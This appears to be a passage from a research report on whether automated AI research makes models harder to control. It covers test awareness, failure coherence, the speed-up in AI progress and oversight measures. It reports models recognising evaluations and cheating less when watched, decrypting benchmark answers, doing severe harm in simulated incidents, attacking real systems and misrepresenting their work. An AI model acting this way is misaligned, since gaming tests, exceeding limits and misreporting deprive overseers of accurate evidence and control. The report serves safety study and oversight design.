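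### Models that notice tests

Developers test a model to estimate how it will behave, so their estimates can be wrong if it behaves differently in tests. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* described cases in which a model looking for information online recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Newer models appear to notice more often that they are being tested. Anthropic uses interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to judge whether it treats a situation as a test and lets this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in the company's automated behavioural audits, this happened in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The post criticises the latest system card for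 saying little about whether noticing a test makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect for Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with more safeguards. The test gave the model a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, a line at the start said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. This line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely reacted, cheating 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it.

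The experiment took a couple of days and covered one artificial task, and its author calls it very tentative. But an effect this large could make test results misleading. Suppose the 7% and 34% held in general, and that Fable 5.2 recognised eight out of ten tests (an invented figure). Its developers would measure a cheating rate of about 12%, while the rate in real use was 34%. On a wider benchmark, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model. Some of that improvement may be real, but some may exist only because Fable 5.2 has learned to recognise tests.

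Noticing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In Anthropic's simulated incidents, the models did severe harm only in runs where they had said that something about the situation was fake. A test may therefore overstate the danger if the model thinks nothing is real, or understate it if the model thinks someone is grading its conduct. Developers who don't know which belief a model holds can't correct their test results just by adding a safety margin.

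Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes by training it rather than by adding a line to its instructions, so the model has less reason to suspect that a particular task is a test. They suggest that researchers could use the same method to measure other traits that test awareness usually obscures.

### Coherent and incoherent failures

Whether developers can predict failures depends partly on the kind of mistake a model makes. It might pursue the wrong goal consistently, or it might do something senseless that serves no goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by running models repeatedly on the same task and splitting their errors into two parts:

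average squared error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the correct answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1. A model that alternates between 1 and 5 has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, so its incoherence is 4/13, or about 0.31.

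Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, in every task and leading model they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and they conclude that making models larger is unlikely to eliminate incoherence by itself.

This is mildly reassuring about takeover, since a system that fails at random is unlikely to carry out a long plan against people. It is less reassuring about accidents, because developers can't predict random failures from the model's goals. OpenAI's agents also showed long projects can go wrong in a fairly coherent way. Individual agents crashed, quarrelled and duplicated each other's work, but hundreds of them pursued the same unwanted aim for days. Messages and shared notes may allow a group to keep pursuing an aim even when individual agents lose track of it.

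Developers' own forecasts are a more direct test of predictability. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5's alignment was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. Three months later, Mythos 5 did severe harm about twice as often as Opus 4.8 in the simulated incidents. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested models on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules.

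Anthropic has added that test, so it should catch the same failure next time. Failures nobody has thought of remain a problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model's propensities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. Either would weaken the case for judging the next model by the last one. Learning from one generation to the next works only if change is fairly gradual, as Shah and colleagues assume in their safety plan.

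### Models that the public hasn't seen

Trends across released models leave out unreleased ones, which may be the most important for automated research. An unreleased research model drove most of the Hugging Face attack, and another was behind one of Anthropic's four incidents. This doesn't prove that unreleased models are less obedient, because Wijk and colleagues don't compare each model's share of the attackers with its share of all the agents that OpenAI launched. But a research prototype may not have had all the safety training and testing that a company normally gives a model before release.

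In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed their company could release its strongest models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

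These employees have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, so their concern deserves more weight than a general survey of opinion. But their concern doesn't show which part of control is getting worse. A model could be too dangerous to release because it misbehaves more often, or because it misbehaves as rarely as before but could now do much more damage. The main remedy is better training in the first case and tighter access in the second.

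The public evidence is enough to reject the claim that every gain in capability makes a model misbehave more. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than older models and better behaved than Mythos 5, and investigations found narrow motives and no secret plans. However, the companies found the faults under investigation only after their models had attacked real systems, and measured behaviour improved just as models became better at recognising tests. The evidence also suggests that lapses by more capable models can do more harm and are harder for developers to predict, but it is mixed on whether they are harder to detect.

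To settle the question, independent investigators would have to study how several generations of models, including unreleased ones, did ordinary work inside the companies. For each generation, they would review a large random sample of that work, with and without the models' written reasoning. They would count the serious lapses, estimate the harm each could have done, and record how many the company's monitors had missed and how many its tests had predicted. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes part of this, including a check on whether training suppresses the evidence of worse misalignment. Investigators could make that check by planting a known fault in a model, giving it the usual safety training and seeing whether they could still find the fault. More capable models would not be harder to control if investigators could still find the planted faults and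 the harm that got past the monitors kept falling over several large gains in capability. They would be harder to control if that harm kept rising despite the companies' best efforts, or if the training hid the planted faults without removing them.

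## How much does automation speed up AI progress?

Developers have less time to study each generation of models when the next one arrives sooner. Automation might raise the pace of AI progress once, as better tools have done before. It would lead to an intelligence explosion only if the faster progress produced better automated researchers quickly enough to raise the pace repeatedly.

### The growth model

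Chan and colleagues use a model that economists developed to study innovation. *A* stands for the quality of AI software, meaning how much a company can get out of a fixed number of chips. *E* stands for the effective amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The number λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour helps. It is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The number β (beta) sets how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

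growth rate = A^(−β) × E^λ

With a fixed human staff, *E* stays the same and growth slows as *A* rises. Full automation changes this because better software supplies more labour. If a company halves the cost of running an AI researcher, it can run twice as many on the same chips. *E* is then proportional to *A*, so E = kA for some constant *k*, and

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

This rises with *A* only if λ is greater than β. The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, must therefore exceed 1.

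*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates these numbers from past progress in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues average its central estimates and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. With these values, a company that has doubled the quality of its software needs about 1.65 times as much labour to keep that quality growing at the same rate. The doubling gives the company twice as much labour, so growth speeds up.

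Better software currently doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The doublings take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 months and so on, and nine of them take about 17 months. Progress is then ten times as fast, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The 17 months start when AI does all the research, which it doesn't yet. The calculation also leaves out any jump in the pace of progress at that moment. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about half a million tokens to do a day of human research. That would match 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. It's unclear how much so many researchers could achieve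 with the same chips for their experiments.

Taken literally, the formula also predicts infinitely many doublings within about 19 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some problems must be solved in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. At some point *r* has to fall below 1.

### The uncertainty about *r*

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, but their 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which progress would slow over time even with full automation.

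The exact value matters a great deal even above 1. This table keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months:

| *r* | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5 years | 8 billion times |
| 1.2 | 2 years 7 months | 90,000 times |
| 1.39 | 17 months | 370 times |
| 1.9 | 9 months | 13 times |

If *r* is 1.1, software would have to become billions of times better on the same chips before progress was ten times as fast, and software might well reach a physical limit first. An explosion would therefore matter for control only if *r* were well above 1 and stayed there long enough.

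Chan and colleagues give reasons why the estimates could be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly during the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers, or from ideas that help only on bigger computers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when computing power is high but fairly small ones when it is low. If past progress did depend on growing computing power, *r* would be lower than the estimates when the number of chips is fixed.

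On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools. They also treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. If no number of ordinary researchers can replace a brilliant one, gains in capability speed up progress more than these estimates assume.

Other problems could push the estimate either way. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. Economists have also tested such models mostly on growth of a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would far exceed that range. The model is useful for showing what an explosion would require, but the 17-month figure is more an illustration than a forecast.

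### What could slow progress down

The model assumes that researchers never run short of computing power for experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025) finds that this assumption could determine whether a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible. On the limited data available, it isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

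Better software wouldn't solve this problem by itself. Suppose a company has enough chips for 20 experiments a year at a tenth of the size of its largest training run. If it makes training twice as efficient, each experiment achieves twice as much, but so does the largest run. An experiment at a tenth of the new scale uses as many chips as before, so the company can still run only 20. It could get around this limit by learning to predict large-scale results from tiny experiments, which researchers can already do to some extent. How well this can work is one of the most important unknowns about *r*.

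Some tasks may also resist automation, and the work left to people would then limit the pace, as it does in safety research. At Anthropic, human code review is already one such bottleneck, and staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. But a bottleneck limits progress only until someone automates it. Chan and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others which finds that automating both software and hardware research quickly enough could in principle produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation.

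Long training runs are another kind of limit, since the largest can take three months or more. Toby Ord's *The dynamics of intelligence explosions* (2026) is a theoretical analysis of how the time between rounds of research could affect an explosion. If every generation required a three-month run, for example, a company could produce at most four generations a year, however good its researchers were. The infinitely many doublings in the simple model would then be impossible.

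That limit would be only partly reassuring. If progress were ten times as fast but new generations still arrived every three months, each generation would bring as much progress as 30 months does at today's pace. Developers would still have three months to study each model, but their findings would be less applicable to the next one. Companies might also avoid the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by making training more efficient.

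Data could run short as well, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. Agents can learn AI research in much the same way, by testing a change and seeing whether it helped. Biology often requires slower and more expensive feedback from the real world, so models' abilities there may lag behind.

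### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct attempt to measure the current pace of AI progress, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

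The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

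METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but is substantially uncertain about this. AI wasn't yet making highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

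Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that last finding. Even so, the result is more convincing because it surprised people who know the subject well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The scores of unreleased models also make it hard to argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and then continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz points out that public models alone could suggest that pattern.

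A doubling in overall progress would imply a much larger speed-up for the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps:

1. Capability grows through better software and through more training compute. If the two had contributed equally and only software sped up, it would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If training compute had contributed half as much as software, the figure would be 2.5. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
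2. Better software requires both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the computing power for experiments hasn't changed, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the necessary speed-up in labour might be about ten.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but it is close to the figure of about 12 that Anthropic staff have informally reported. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company thought was somewhat too high. These estimates rely on people's impressions of their own productivity, and METR has found that such impressions can be inflated.

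METR's result doesn't show that *r* is above 1, because *r* describes a company whose research is fully automated, and people still do much of the work at Anthropic. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year, but Cotra's reasoning also implies that AI has to keep getting more useful just to maintain the doubled pace.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the share of the speed-up credited to AI. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as the cause. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling progress through labour alone would take more than seven times as much labour, but only three times as much if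 the computing power for experiments also tripled.

Tadepalli concludes that AI's share falls below half once the extra computing power is counted. This would be good news for control, because governments can limit computing power more easily than good ideas, but it wouldn't slow the acceleration in the meantime.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help caused the acceleration at all. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited AI's help with that jump. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. That might explain why the speed-up looks smaller when METR includes all developers, though METR suggests that Anthropic's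 earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the part of this argument about 2024. It finds that progress on most of its measures accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, which recent training hasn't focused on.

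If reasoning models caused Anthropic's acceleration, progress should settle at the new pace, but if AI labour caused it, the pace should probably rise again as the models improve. A year of data is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the evidence that persuaded METR is mostly redacted.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Benchmarks become less useful as models approach full marks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. OpenAI has therefore proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Loss is the logarithm of "perplexity". A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four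 equally likely options.

In November 2026 OpenAI published 13 models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen seven times as fast since then, by 0.156 a year. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year in the first period and by 14% a year in the second.

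AI's help with research could explain this, but so could a backlog of delayed improvements. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described the model at the bend in the graph as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Such a delay would exaggerate the change by making the earlier years look slow and the later months look fast. gw considers this the leading explanation, but doesn't claim that it is definitely what happened. That seems right, since the dramatic part of the trend covers less than a year at one company.

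Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. The loss data therefore don't show how fast overall capability is growing, though they make it less likely that the acceleration is only an effect of training models for benchmarks.

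### AI agents as researchers

An AI system could speed up research a great deal without being able to do it alone. This distinction matters for the growth model, which assumes that people are no longer needed.

AI does best when someone else has set the goal. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

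Anthropic also tested models' judgement at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models are becoming useful for catching mistakes, but a company that replaced its researchers' choices with the models' suggestions would probably lose more good decisions than it gained.

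The evidence on whether AI can do research more independently is mixed. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. In some situations, AI can also predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

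These limits are compatible with METR's estimate. If people supply the ideas and AI carries them out ten times as fast, a company can progress twice as fast even if its agents invent very little. Anthropic argues that such a company could go further, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, rather than from rare flashes of insight. That is plausible for the next year or two, but an explosion is unlikely to start while progress still depends on how many good ideas people have.

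AI systems sometimes misrepresent their work. A company that accepts its agents' reports without checking them could believe that its research is speeding up when it is mostly producing weak findings, and it might make the same mistake about its safety research.

### Reaction time

Suppose a company takes 13 weeks to evaluate the safety of a new model. At today's pace, AI makes three months of progress during the evaluation. If a year of today's progress takes only five weeks, AI makes about two and a half years of today's progress during the same evaluation.

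According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that took people about four minutes in March 2024. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of 12 hours, 180 times as long. At ten times today's pace, by the time an evaluation of a model like Opus 3 ended, the company might already be using something better than Opus 4.6. Even accurate results could then be almost useless for judging the system in use.

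The company could instead wait for the results before building or using anything stronger, but the faster AI advances, the more progress it gives up by waiting. A thirteen-week wait would set the company back by two and a half years of progress, and a rival that skipped its evaluation would gain that much ground. So even if a safeguard works as well as ever, a company in a race has a stronger reason to drop it.

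Speed doesn't raise the risk if everything that keeps AI safe speeds up by the same factor. If capability research and all the safeguards ran ten times as fast, the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner. The danger comes from whatever can't keep up:

progress during a check = pace × (time AI can shorten ÷ speed-up + time it can't shorten)

Suppose 10 of the 13 weeks are spent running tests, which AI can do ten times as fast, and people need the other three to understand the results and decide what to do. The evaluation then takes four weeks, three of which are human work. If AI progress is ten times as fast as today, those four weeks bring as much progress as 40 weeks do now. That is down from two and a half years' worth, but still about three times as much as occurs during an evaluation today.

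Software safeguards can mostly keep pace. A monitor that reads an agent's actions can run as fast as the agent, and AI can look for flaws in code as fast as other AI writes it. Fixing the flaws may take longer. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and that the hard part then was patching them quickly enough.

Other safeguards take time even if AI speeds up research. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Anthropic adds that greater intelligence doesn't shorten the wait to learn what a drug does over decades of use, or let a country hold an election sooner than its constitution allows. It also cites arms control, where countries took decades to develop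 ways to check that others were keeping their promises. Legislatures, courts and the training of new inspectors are slow for similar reasons.

Many of these protect society from what AI can do, so they matter most for preventing misuse and the gradual or political loss of control. Preventing the active kind of loss depends more on checks inside the company, which are easier to speed up but also have to keep pace with researchers' work. If Cotra's estimate is right, that work has sped up about tenfold while capability has grown only twice as fast as before. Reviewers would then face something closer to the tenfold increase, so oversight could fall behind long before the pace of capability looked alarming.

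Fast progress isn't dangerous in itself. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, while also finding it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Speed can even reduce some dangers. If a poorly secured model poses a risk every month it stays in use, replacing it sooner with a safer one lowers the total risk.

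One way to deal with the mismatch is to make progress wait for the safeguards. Kaplan says that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures. They would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. This is better than a fixed-length pause because the wait would last as long as the safety work required. But a limit on loss alone would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also spend the wait finding better training methods and progress even faster once it ended.

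### Data that would settle the question

The workshop that Toner and colleagues describe produced four pictures of what automation might do:

| Scenario | Pace of progress | People's part in the research |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards nothing |
| Fizzle | Flattens fairly early | Shrinks as automation spreads |
| Amdahl's law | Limited by tasks AI can't do | Stays close |
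| Expanding pie | May be very fast | Stays central, as new kinds of human work keep appearing |

Amdahl's law is the computing principle that the speed of a whole process is limited by the parts that haven't been sped up. The expanding pie is the most hopeful scenario for control, because progress could be very fast while people remained necessary.

Today's evidence fits all four scenarios. AI is doing more of the work and progress has probably sped up, but that would happen both at the start of an explosion and just before a plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will show in advance which scenario is coming, because each side can explain away what it sees. When AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress blame a lack of general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame poor software that someone will soon fix. When AI takes over more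 tasks, the second group expects the rest to follow, and the first replies that the easy tasks always go first. Similarly, if a predicted bottleneck hasn't appeared, it may not exist or may not have started to matter yet.

This is a good reason to be cautious about forecasts, but some data would still narrow the disagreement. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. These figures would improve estimates of *r* and help test Tadepalli's objection. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capability and safety, but the company dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

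Toner and colleagues also suggest tracking how quickly AI moves up from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the last two, and they warn that AI may show little progress on them until shortly before full automation. If people keep taking on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones, that would be evidence for the expanding pie. They also suggest measuring how much data a system needs to learn an unfamiliar task, to find out whether skill at AI research carries over to other fields.

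Companies could learn more from randomised trials than from watching trends. A company could randomly assign similar research teams different amounts of AI labour and computing power for several months, then compare how much each team improved training efficiency. If teams with more AI labour but the same computing power did little better, the computing power available for experiments would be limiting progress, and an explosion would be unlikely without many more chips. If their gains grew in proportion to their labour, the case for an explosion would be much stronger. The company would have to repeat the trial as automation increased, because results from teams with ten times the usual labour may not hold for a workforce equivalent to millions of people.

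## Will people keep understanding and authority?

Even a fast safety check is useful only if someone understands the result and has the authority to act on it. A company's researchers may understand a dangerous flaw but have no authority to stop the training run, or its board may have that authority but not know when to use it.

### Review as the bottleneck

Reading a colleague's code usually takes less time than writing it, so a company whose staff write all the code can also have staff check it. Once AI does the writing, checking becomes the slowest step. Anthropic expects that once Claude writes code as well as its staff do, they will stop writing code entirely and review Claude's instead.

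The typical engineer at Anthropic now merges eight times as much code as in 2024, so checking it all as carefully as before would take about eight times as much reviewing. The company now uses AI for some of the reviewing.

The company's automated reviewer would have caught a third of the bugs behind past website incidents. That is more impressive than it sounds, because highly skilled engineers wrote the code and missed those bugs. But the test covered accidental bugs, not deliberate sabotage. An automated reviewer can also catch a fault without anyone at the company learning how the code works.

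Anthropic's staff now correct Claude or take over from it less often than a year ago. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. People make fewer corrections when the work improves, but also when they stop checking it closely. One employee told the company that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

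Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI's work to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does. They looked for signs of this in public software projects run by 224 organisations that work on AI, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the months up to June 2026. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end. People still reviewed about 80% of the proposed changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines on those changes fell to 46% of the earlier rate. For changes that showed signs of AI use, comments fell to 36% of the earlier rate. If the typical contributor is representative, reviewers were writing about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but on nearly three times as much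 code.

People were least likely to review changes from accounts that use automation to submit hundreds a quarter. They reviewed fewer than 30% of these changes, down from about half in early 2024, though the share was nearer 40% among projects that were active throughout. Fewer comments could partly mean cleaner code, and AI companies may review their private code differently. Still, experiments suggest that relying on AI can weaken understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised trials by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the concepts less well, on average, and were worse at reading and debugging code, without working significantly faster.

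### An oral examination for research teams

Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit", which tests the people responsible for a piece of research instead of the software they produced. It resembles the oral defence of a doctoral thesis:

1. Independent auditors working inside the company choose a completed experiment, a change to the training method or some other important piece of work. They choose some at random and others because something looks wrong.
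2. They study the code, results and records without telling the team.
3. They call a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display its work but not to answer questions.
4. For each important aspect, at least one person must be able to explain what the team did, why, and how it could fail. The auditors look for evidence that someone understood this when the team approved the work, so cramming shouldn't help.
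5. The team passes, passes with conditions or fails.

After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team could show that it understood the work. If a team failed repeatedly, the company would also withdraw the affected releases and suspend the team's right to make new ones. When the only expert on an important system left, their colleagues would have about two months to relearn it.

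If a share *f* of projects would fail and the auditors choose *n* of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one that fails. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance, and 17 would find none about 42% of the time. A small number of audits can therefore reveal a general collapse in understanding but could easily miss a few badly understood projects, one of which might be important.

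The audit doesn't require anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does, beyond what experts in the field already know. That is reasonable, since nobody could meet a higher standard. But a team could pass the audit and still have built a model with aims nobody intended. The audit tests whether people understand how they made a model, and they would need other methods to find out what the model had learned.

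No company has tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that the grading standards are immature. Auditors who depend on a company for income or access may be lenient, and a company racing its competitors has a reason to weaken the test. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection would be a legal requirement that applied to all competitors and didn't let a company choose its own auditor.

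### Measures of the oversight gap

An audit examines a few projects in depth. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures that would follow automation and its effects across a whole company. Several of them help to estimate what they call the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Automation can widen or narrow the gap. AI agents produce more work to check, and they may make more errors than people do, or errors that are harder to notice. But they also leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees wouldn't accept. Agents can free researchers from routine coding, although the researchers may spend the extra time making models more capable instead of checking them. Chan and colleagues also distinguish the oversight a company achieves from the oversight it is capable of, because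 a company with enough experts and tools may still decide not to pay for the checking.

Some of the measures, such as the number of researchers and the share of spending that goes on computing power, show how far automation has gone. These six are more directly about understanding and authority:

| Measure | What it would help to show | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make the choices that matter | Fairly low |
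| Record of how researchers spend their time | How much time they spend checking | Fairly low |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | How much authority people have handed over | Fairly low |
| Count of AI attempts to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | Moderate |
| Planted sabotage | What share of it the company's checks catch | Moderate to high |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Whether errors are escaping review | High |

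Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. A company might safely give AI a larger role in major decisions, but not if defects in AI's work were also rising. They suggest that governments collect the commercially sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

Bodkin and colleagues object that many of these measures reveal a problem only after it has happened, and that none has a threshold at which the company must stop. Both criticisms are fair. The measures are better than the audits for spotting a trend but worse for forcing a response.

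### Thresholds for automated research

Several developers have published safety frameworks in which they set capability thresholds and promise stronger precautions once a model reaches them. Their thresholds for automated AI research differ considerably.

- **Anthropic.** As Cotra summarises the policy of July 2026, the company must observe or expect progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other resources.
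- **OpenAI.** The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months running.
- **Google DeepMind.** The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated progress and a higher one for AI that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

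Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically stop the research. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. Google DeepMind recommends tighter security and reviews a written safety argument before large-scale internal use. Anthropic has continued its research since meeting its threshold, and it publishes risk reports in which it argues that the danger from its models remains low.

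These rules also leave a lot to the company's own judgement. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR saw. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

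METR had criticised an earlier edition too. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said the February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

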